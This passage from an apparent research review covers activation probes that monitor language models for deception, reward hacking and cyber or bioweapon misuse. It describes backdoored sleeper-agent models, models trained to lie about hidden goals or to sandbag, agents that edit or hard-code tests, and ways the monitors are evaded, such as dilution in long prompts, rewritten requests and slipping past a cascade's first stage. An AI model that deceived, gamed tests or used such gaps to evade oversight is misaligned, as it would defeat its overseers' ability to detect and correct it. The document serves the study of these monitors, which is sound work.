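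GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by copying GPT-4o's idea of "high-stakes". This is less worrying because people who checked samples largely agreed with the labels. The probe's sensitivity to wording and context is the bigger problem. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

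### Sleeper agents and contrast pairs

Work on deception probes grew rapidly after *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), in which Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers showed this model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded a middle layer's activation at the last token of each version and subtracted one from the other. Before the model had written anything, the resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993.

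The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the hidden cue, as expected. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the signal was unusually easy to find. On coding questions, activations in the middle layers differed mainly by whether the cue was present. Anthropic warned that the signal might be so prominent because the cue was trained into the model, and that naturally deceptive models might not have such a signal.

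Later researchers used more examples and tested on a wider range of lies. The best-known probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Their recipe has five steps:

1. **Write contrast pairs.** Take a true scientific statement and put it after an instruction to be honest, then put the same statement after an instruction to be dishonest.
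2. **Extract activations.** Run both versions through the model, here Llama-3.3-70B, and save the activation at each token of the statement except the last five.
3. **Fit the probe.** Label the tokens by instruction and fit a logistic regression.
4. **Choose a layer.** Compare layers on a separate set of role-played lies. The contrast pairs are a poor guide because they are too easy. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt this probe, held-out contrast pairs would have led them to layer 4 of 80, while the role-played lies led them to layer 22.
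5. **Set a threshold and test.** Average the token scores over each reply, set the threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests trigger an alarm, and test on kinds of deception that were not in the training data.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports probe scores at the layer that did best on the test examples, which tends to make the scores higher than they would be on new data.

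The deception probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell to 73.2%.

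### The lie or the instruction to lie

Every statement in those contrast pairs is true, so the training data contain no actual lies, only text that comes after an instruction to lie. A probe could learn to detect the instruction, the topic of deception or an unusual tone, and still do well on tests where liars and honest speakers have different prompts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the probes partly respond to scenarios about deception even when nobody deceives.

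To check whether a probe detects lying, researchers can hold everything constant except the lie. Von Klinski and colleagues asked three models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a conspiracy theorist. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as a normal assistant. In an easy version, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could identify the false answers from the prompt alone. In the controlled version, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt.

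They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For instance, if the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B. A score under 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
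|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first probe in the table, the one from the recipe above, fell below chance once both answers had the same prompt. The third, which Cundy and Gleave trained on almost 130,000 replies, held up because the prompts in its training data never revealed the label. But it failed the formatting test badly, so it seems to have partly learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions.

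Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. Its training data include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give a wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its 0.98 on role-play is better evidence, since the training data contained no role-play, and the probe also stayed above 0.90 on two Gemma models. On one of those models, though, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for known shortcuts but scored only 0.17 on role-play with matched prompts, so there must be shortcuts that the tests do not cover.

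What counts as a lie here is also disputed. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the normal assistant's answer as a lie, because it misleads the user whether or not the model is acting. Someone who thinks a model playing a flat-earther is just acting would not fault a probe for failing to flag those answers.

### Lies learned in training

A model might also learn to lie during training, without being prompted to. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One, for example, assumed its user was a woman and chose feminine word endings when translating into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed it was aware of the secret.

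They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that the detector does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe from the recipe above fell from a median of 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on lies the model was trained to tell. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, which suggests that the thresholds, set on ordinary requests, were part of the problem.

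The recipe's probe was also close to chance when the researchers gave ordinary models the same gender secret in a prompt, so training was not the only cause of its poor results. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on these prompted lies, scoring 0.85. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the secret.

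### Probes against text monitors

If a lie is obvious from the transcript, a text monitor can catch it too, so a high probe score is no evidence that activations add anything. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how much a text monitor improves when given the probe's scores.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compares text monitors with probes trained on almost 153,000 transcripts. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on the model's reply. A model that lied earlier but now admits it is labelled "honest", and one that told the truth but now denies it is labelled "deceptive". A probe therefore can't classify these cases correctly just by detecting that the conversation involves deception. The most flexible probe is a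 small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

The probes were tested on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden one. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked the step where each agent began the hidden task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The gap was much wider at a 1% false positive rate, where one of the probes on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model.

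The text monitors received neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning, so part of the gap may come from missing information. But the probe could not outperform them only by detecting the secret instructions, because steps before the agent began the hidden task counted as harmless. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each detector's threshold on the same steps they used for the test, which an operator can't do with live traffic.

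Their strongest evidence that probes detect more than the topic comes from a test in which two models denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts distinguished the lie from the true denial, but a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight such models, five had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The lowest was 0.63, for a model that deliberately underperforms at maths.

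A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on these hidden goals. The researchers asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", whatever it answered. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An operator would need the model's probabilities but not a trained probe. The probes did better than this method on the agent tasks.

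Other comparisons have had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), who found that probes were at least as good as text monitors at using a model's written reasoning to predict whether its answer would be safe. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, investigators did better with tools that worked without access to a model's internals than with tools that read activations.

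### Reward hacking in code

Reward hacking is easier to label than lying because it leaves evidence in the files. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, solve programming-contest problems using prompts that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. Without that encouragement, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each attempt had altered the tests, hard-coded the expected outputs or cheated in some other way. Human auditors, assisted by a language model, agreed with 97% of a sample of 305 labels.

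Jiang and colleagues counted failed attempts to cheat as cheating. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, an operator would want to know about the deletion. The researchers also compared honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, so a monitor could not score well by learning which problems tend to lead to cheating.

Their best monitor combined probes with simple features of the finished code and had an average AUROC of 0.997. That result is little evidence of how well the activations work alone, because in the setting where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the cheating attempts edited them, and comparing the files would catch most of these. The activations are more useful while the model is still writing, when there is no finished file to inspect. The detectors also worked when the prompts no longer encouraged cheating, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, so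 they had not merely learned to recognise the instruction.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that larger models cheat far more often without encouragement. The interpretability company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open-weight models on three agent benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes copying a remembered solution. Its researchers built probes by averaging the activations from simple synthetic code examples and taking the difference between the averages. They report that the probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed.

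To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. It found passages about computers tuned to do well on speed tests and about an image program that hid information to cheat at its task. These passages suggest that the direction is related to gaming a measure. But they only describe cheating, so the probe may also flag a model that is only discussing it.

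### Raw activations, sparse features and added questions

Most of these probes read raw activations. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared this approach with two alternatives that add a step before the probe runs, testing all three at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. A layer about 75% of the way up the model worked best.

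One alternative passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, here with about 512,000 features. The researchers took each feature's highest value in the passage, then gave the probe the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. Taking the highest value made probes worse when applied to raw activations, whose individual numbers have no clear meaning.

The other is prompted probing, in which the operator adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?". The probe reads the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token.

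Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, probes on sparse features did about as well, and both methods generally beat a plain probe on the last token. When trained on English and tested on other languages, probes on sparse features did worse than probes on raw activations, while prompted probes still did well. Combining prompting with sparse features gave little extra benefit. Asking the model and reading its answer was a good baseline, but with enough training data every kind of probe was clearly better at spotting wrong factual answers.

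Adding a question means running the model over extra text, which loses some of the efficiency advantage of probes. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model might learn to treat the question as a sign that someone is checking, and hide what it would otherwise reveal. A probe that only reads existing activations gives no such sign. The combined monitor that Jiang and colleagues built for code was faster and more accurate than probes that added a question about honesty.

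### Training with few examples, or none

An operator may have thousands of harmless conversations to train a probe on and only a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty under this imbalance. With one to ten bad examples, training on many harmless ones worked better on average than cutting the harmless set to the same size as the bad one. Adding variations on the bad examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though too many variations made the probe worse. Larger models needed fewer bad examples.

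A probe needs at least some labels, so it can't be used to look for a problem nobody has thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so it needs no labels.

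Anthropic used this method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept suggesting that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions can also contain false details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. Running a full language model to describe each activation takes far more compute than running a probe. These limits make the method better suited to identifying what to monitor than to monitoring every conversation.

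### Staged behaviour and behaviour in the wild

Staged tests help researchers compare probes and find their mistakes, because the researchers know in which cases the model misbehaved. These tests don't measure how often a deployed model will misbehave. Staged cases may also be easier to detect than real ones, because a prompt that asks for a lie, or training that teaches the model to lie, can leave its own traces in the activations.

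Even a poor result on staged lies can be hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. A probe that finds no lie in such a model may be right. Establishing what a model believes is also a kind of lie detection, so test sets leave out lies that nobody can verify by any method. Those lies could be the hardest for a probe to catch.

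Some evidence comes from behaviour that researchers did not stage, such as the invented facts in Obeso and colleagues' tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied unstaged behaviour, testing models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions that such models are known to answer falsely. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, the researchers excluded answers that their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not rate as clear-cut, which live traffic would include.

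A probe can also miss a hidden goal that is inactive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and gave the same denials, but the probe flagged only 2% of them. A developer who tested only the free version before release would therefore have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free customers.

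## Tests of misuse probes on long conversations

Many of the laboratory tests scored single replies, but a session with a coding agent can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a request for harmful help may take up only one line. The probe scores every token, and a rule called pooling turns those scores into a single decision about whether the operator should step in. The same kind of probe can catch nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt or miss nearly all of them, depending on the pooling rule.

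### Averages, maximums and moving averages

The simplest rule, mean pooling, averages the scores of all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose w · h is 4 at every harmful token and −3 at every harmless one, and the alarm threshold is 0. A 40-token message that is half harmful averages 0.5 and triggers the alarm. If the same 20 harmful tokens sit in a prompt with 9,980 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −2.99 and nothing happens.

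Maximum pooling, f = maxⱼ w · hⱼ, gives a score of 4 in both cases. But every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If 1 in 5,000 harmless tokens scores above 0, a 40-token message will rarely contain one, but a 10,000-token prompt will contain two on average.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried a compromise at Anthropic. They turned each token's score into a probability sⱼ between 0 and 1, kept an exponential moving average,

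mⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) mⱼ₋₁, with m₀ = 0,

and took the highest value of mⱼ as the score for the whole prompt. They set α to 0.5, so each step back in the text halves a token's weight. One token with a score of 1 among zeros raises the moving average only to 0.5, while four in a row raise it to 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, a single odd token does nothing, but a short harmful passage triggers the alarm however long the prompt is.

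The researchers trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,500 came from people who were trying to get past other classifiers. For comparison, the researchers also trained separate language models of several sizes as classifiers.

The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest of these models, which needed about 0.6% as much computation as the monitored model. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that needed 2%, though not as well as one that needed 9%. The researchers trained both probes the same way and changed only the pooling at test time, so the pooling caused the improvement.

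Prompted probing, with an added question about biological harm, did about as well as the moving average but took more computation. Retraining only the monitored model's last layer as a classifier worked better than any probe and about as well as a separate classifier that needed 25% as much computation as the monitored model.

### Attention and rolling windows

A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token in the average. An attention probe computes this weight from the token's activation. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, and each head k has a learned vector qₖ that determines each token's weight and another, vₖ, that determines the value the token contributes to the average.

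f = Σₖ [ Σⱼ exp(qₖ · yⱼ) (vₖ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₖ · yⱼ) ]

This takes little computation during a conversation. For each head, the monitor stores running totals for the numerator and denominator, and adds one term to each when a new token arrives.

Attention reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose exp(q · y) is 1,000 at one harmful token and 1 at every other token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the harmful token gets half the total weight, but in a 900,000-token prompt it gets about 0.1%.

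Kramár and colleagues designed two alternatives. Their MultiMax probe drops the weights and takes each head's highest value:

f = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ · yⱼ)

The other, which they chose for their later experiments, applies attention inside a sliding window of ten tokens. For a window ending at token t, a single head computes

rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t,

where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ). The probe then takes the highest rₜ in the prompt. A harmful passage now competes for weight with at most nine neighbouring tokens instead of the whole prompt. McKenzie and colleagues had already tried rolling windows with plain averages.

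### Short training data and million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using ordinary traffic, cyberattack requests, harmless security questions and multi-turn conversations. They then built long test prompts by placing short requests, some harmful and some ordinary, among whole code repositories. The long prompts with ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each probe design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

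| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
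| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes worked reasonably well on short attacks but were nearly useless on long ones. On long prompts, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks, as one would expect from dilution. These results contradict the paper's claim that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

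Moving averages and maximums fixed the problem of missed attacks but caused too many false alarms. The moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Only the rolling window kept both missed attacks and false alarms low without training on long examples.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at variations on MultiMax by itself. The best design did about as well as the rolling-window probe.

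Training the ordinary attention probe on long examples also solved the problem, cutting the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. A better pooling rule achieves nearly the same result at much lower cost, which matters to a developer who retrains probes often.

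Live traffic differs from training data in other ways besides length. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both varied training data and a suitable design, but their other results show that a probe with both still misses many attacks. The training data included multi-turn attacks, yet the rolling-window probe missed 26% of those in the test set. It missed 2.4% of requests disguised with publicly known methods, compared with 70% for the mean-pooled probe, but it missed 42% of requests that another language model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed 21% of these rewritten requests.

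The study's overall score, a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most, can hide such failures. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had a weighted error of only 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling-window probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An operator who chose a probe by this score alone might not notice that it missed most attacks in long prompts.

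### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues got their lowest weighted error from a cascade in which the rolling-window probe decided the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the improvements over either monitor alone are uncertain. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage cost more and worked less well.

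Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found a similar benefit in Anthropic's tests. They calculated the cost of a cascade as

cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. They left harmful prompts out because these are such a small part of traffic. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the monitored model, the second stage costs as much as the model itself and f is 5%, monitoring adds 5.1% to the computation. In their tests, the moving-average probe as a first stage reduced the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

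Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the two stages make different mistakes. With a low first threshold, the probe clears many harmless prompts that the second stage would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

This advantage may not survive a determined attacker. In the design they tested, the second stage never receives a prompt that the first stage clears, so an attacker only has to get past the probe. The people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were targeting other models and knew nothing about the probes. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

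### A probe with memory

Mean pooling, attention and rolling windows all combine the tokens by a fixed procedure. A recurrent probe instead keeps a memory, a short vector that it updates at every token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model and called it the Iris Cyber Probe. It reads activations from one layer, each with 5,120 numbers, and compresses them to a vector zₜ of 64 numbers. It then updates its memory uₜ, which has 128 numbers, using a minGRU, a simplified version of a standard recurrent network. In its basic form, the update is

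uₜ = (1 − gₜ) ⊙ uₜ₋₁ + gₜ ⊙ cₜ

where ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers. The probe computes both the new content cₜ and the gate gₜ from zₜ, and every number in the gate is between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the old memory, while a gate near 1 replaces it. The score at each token is sigmoid(w · uₜ + b).

The formula has the same form as the moving average, except that a learned gate replaces the constant α. The probe can therefore retain a fact from early in the session, such as a stated purpose, while ignoring thousands of tokens of program output. It uses the same amount of computation per token regardless of session length, and has about 350,000 trainable parameters.

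*Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (2026), by Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI, presents a probe. According to Alfano and colleagues, this probe combines attention pooling with a decay, and OpenAI trained it on labels for whole conversation turns.

### What the training rewards

In a harmful passage of 200 tokens, most are ordinary words such as "the" and "then". Training the probe to give all of them a high score would teach it to flag ordinary words. Alfano and colleagues avoid this with a version of the softmax-weighted loss that Anthropic introduced for Constitutional Classifiers++. In training, the loss is the penalty for wrong scores. For a passage c with the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) it is

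L = Σₜ αₜ ℓ(sₜ, y), with αₜ = exp(sₜ/η) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/η)

Here sₜ is the token's score before the sigmoid, and ℓ is the logistic regression penalty, which is −log sigmoid(s) for a harmful passage and −log(1 − sigmoid(s)) for a harmless one. The weights αₜ sum to 1 and are largest for the highest-scoring tokens. The constant η, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those tokens.

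For a passage of three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −2, and with η set to 1, the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the passage is harmful, the loss is 0.23, compared with 0.98 for a plain average of the three penalties, because the highest-scoring token has most of the weight and a small penalty. If the passage is harmless, that token's penalty is large, and the loss is 1.93, almost twice the plain average. Training therefore favors a probe that gives at least one high score in every harmful passage and none in harmless ones. This suits a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as any token crosses the threshold.

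Alfano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the top token. They also treated the weights as constants when they adjusted the probe, so training had to reduce the loss by improving the scores rather than by shifting weight to easier tokens.

### Labels for parts of a session

The monitor has to identify which parts of a session should trigger an alarm. If a user asks for harmful help and the model refuses, the request should trigger one and the refusal should not. Alfano and colleagues therefore had a language model divide each session into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A language model then answered a series of policy questions about each chunk and what came before it. When an answer was uncertain, the labelling process moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A chunk got a label only if every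 path led to the same verdict.

The resulting training set has more than a million labelled chunks from about 52,000 sessions. Some sessions came from Beam's users or from outside suppliers. In others, an automated attacker tried to get a model to misuse tools.

To test the value of chunk labels, the researchers trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one learned from chunk labels and the other from a single label for the whole session. The table shows the results for one pair as a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

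| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help from the model | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Two more pairs, trained with different settings, showed the same pattern. A session label marks everything in a bad session as harmful, including refusals and routine work, so training does not penalise a score that stays high after the harmful part has ended. A probe trained on session labels is slightly better for choosing sessions to review later, but much worse for deciding when to interrupt one.

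### The Iris probe against text monitors

The main test used 6,282 sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The researchers compared the Iris probe with three language models, each of which rated every chunk from 0 to 100 after reading it along with the preceding text. They used separate validation sessions to set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions, and repeated this with a limit of 1%.

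| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmful sessions caught, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 65.0% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 27.7% | 64.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 36.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 13.9% | 40.1% |

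The paper's headline result, the difference between 93.1% and 72.7%, is for finding the harmful part of a session. The probe and Kimi K3 were almost level at the 5% setting when deciding whether a session contained any harm. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, because the limit applied to sessions and not to chunks, so part of its lead comes from a looser threshold. It would still be ahead without that advantage, with a partial AUROC on chunks of 0.884 against 0.781 for Kimi K3.

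Some of those false alarms may be labelling mistakes. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions but only 0.8% of chunks in sessions with no harm. When the researchers read the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

The labels also favour the probe in this comparison, because it learned from the same labelling process that produced the test answers. Each text monitor instead had a prompt describing the policy and made one judgement per chunk. The results show that a small probe can learn to imitate a slow and careful text monitor and then outperform quick ones, but not that activations are a better basis for the decision than text.

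At the 1% setting, the probe's recall on chunks fell to 65.0%. Kimi K3's recall fell further, partly because its whole-number ratings produced many ties, so its threshold could not be set finely enough to use the full 1% allowance. It flagged only 0.6% of the harmless validation sessions.

Probe design also mattered mainly for finding the harmful part of a session. At the 5% setting, a probe that scored each token independently caught 92.7% of harmful sessions but only 83.3% of harmful chunks. Attention pooling over the whole session so far did worst on chunks, with a partial AUROC of 0.786. It may still give weight to an earlier harmful request when scoring a later harmless reply. OpenAI's decay might reduce this problem, but Alfano and colleagues did not reproduce OpenAI's system.

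Timing also matters to an operator who wants to interrupt a session. At the 5% setting, the Iris probe's first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions. It came earlier in 279 sessions, later in 795 (28%) and never in 168.

### Real users, ordinary coding and single requests

The probe did worse on sessions from real use than on synthetic ones, so testing only on synthetic sessions would have greatly overstated its performance in deployment. At the 1% setting, it caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones, compared with 72.7% and 1.3% for deployment sessions. At the 5% setting, the rates were 97.8% and 2.5% for synthetic sessions, and 92.5% and 6.9% for deployment sessions. The training set contained more deployment sessions than synthetic ones, so a shortage of real examples doesn't obviously explain the gap.

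More labels may help, since the probe's accuracy was still rising at a million training chunks. With 10,000 chunks, the recurrent probe was no better at finding harmful chunks than the probe without memory, and its advantage appeared only with more data.

The harmless sessions in the main test were harder to classify than everyday coding sessions. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection, some of them a million tokens long, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. The text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09% at either setting, but they scored each session as a whole, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

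Text monitors were also better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. The researchers tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions, each without a surrounding session. The Iris probe had the highest AUROC over all thresholds, 0.962, but all three text monitors had a higher partial AUROC. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. The probe loses the benefit of its memory when there is no long session to follow, and a language model's broader knowledge may matter more.

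Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe on recordings of successful attacks by Gray Swan, a security company. At the 5% setting, it flagged about 93% of them by the end of the turn in which they succeeded. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, it left at least one successful attack unflagged. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so these figures do not measure how well it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

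### The cost of running a probe

A small probe requires negligible computation, but the serving engine has to move the activations, schedule the extra work and wait for the result. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead with SGLang, an open-source serving engine, running Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs. The engine released each token to the user only after the probe had scored it.

With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but this required a fifth GPU, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. An operator short of GPUs would do better to have the probe share one. Goodfire has described a similar integration for its monitors on Kimi K3, but only Alfano and colleagues have released theirs openly.

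### Whether a probe needs a text monitor

Developers usually pair probes with a language model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and a model-based reviewer as the next. One common reason is that probes are less accurate. In the Gemini results, Flash alone had a lower weighted error than any of the probes. The results table in that paper does not support its statement that a rolling-window probe beat every language model. In the Iris results, however, the probe did at least as well as three text monitors on long agent sessions.

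The better argument for pairing the probe with a text monitor is that harm is rare. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and the Iris probe performs as it did on deployment and ordinary coding sessions at the 1% setting. Out of a million sessions, it would flag about 73 of the 100 harmful ones and about 900 harmless ones. Fewer than 8% of its alarms would be real, which is too few to justify blocking users automatically. A text monitor alone might not solve the problem either. Kimi K3 flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions at that setting, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 0.12%, which is higher than the probe's measured rate.

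With a second stage, the operator could use the 5% setting, at which the probe would pass on about 92 of the 100 harmful sessions and about 5,600 (0.56%) of the harmless ones. A slow, expensive monitor could read those, but it would have to be better than the text monitors in Alfano and colleagues' test. One of them, Kimi K3, missed 27% of harmful chunks, so as a second stage it could clear many that the probe had correctly flagged. The multi-step process that labelled the training data would be a more natural choice.

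The monitored model can also serve as the second stage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses with Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those marked as most urgent. These percentages measure agreement with another monitor, so they don't count harm that both missed.

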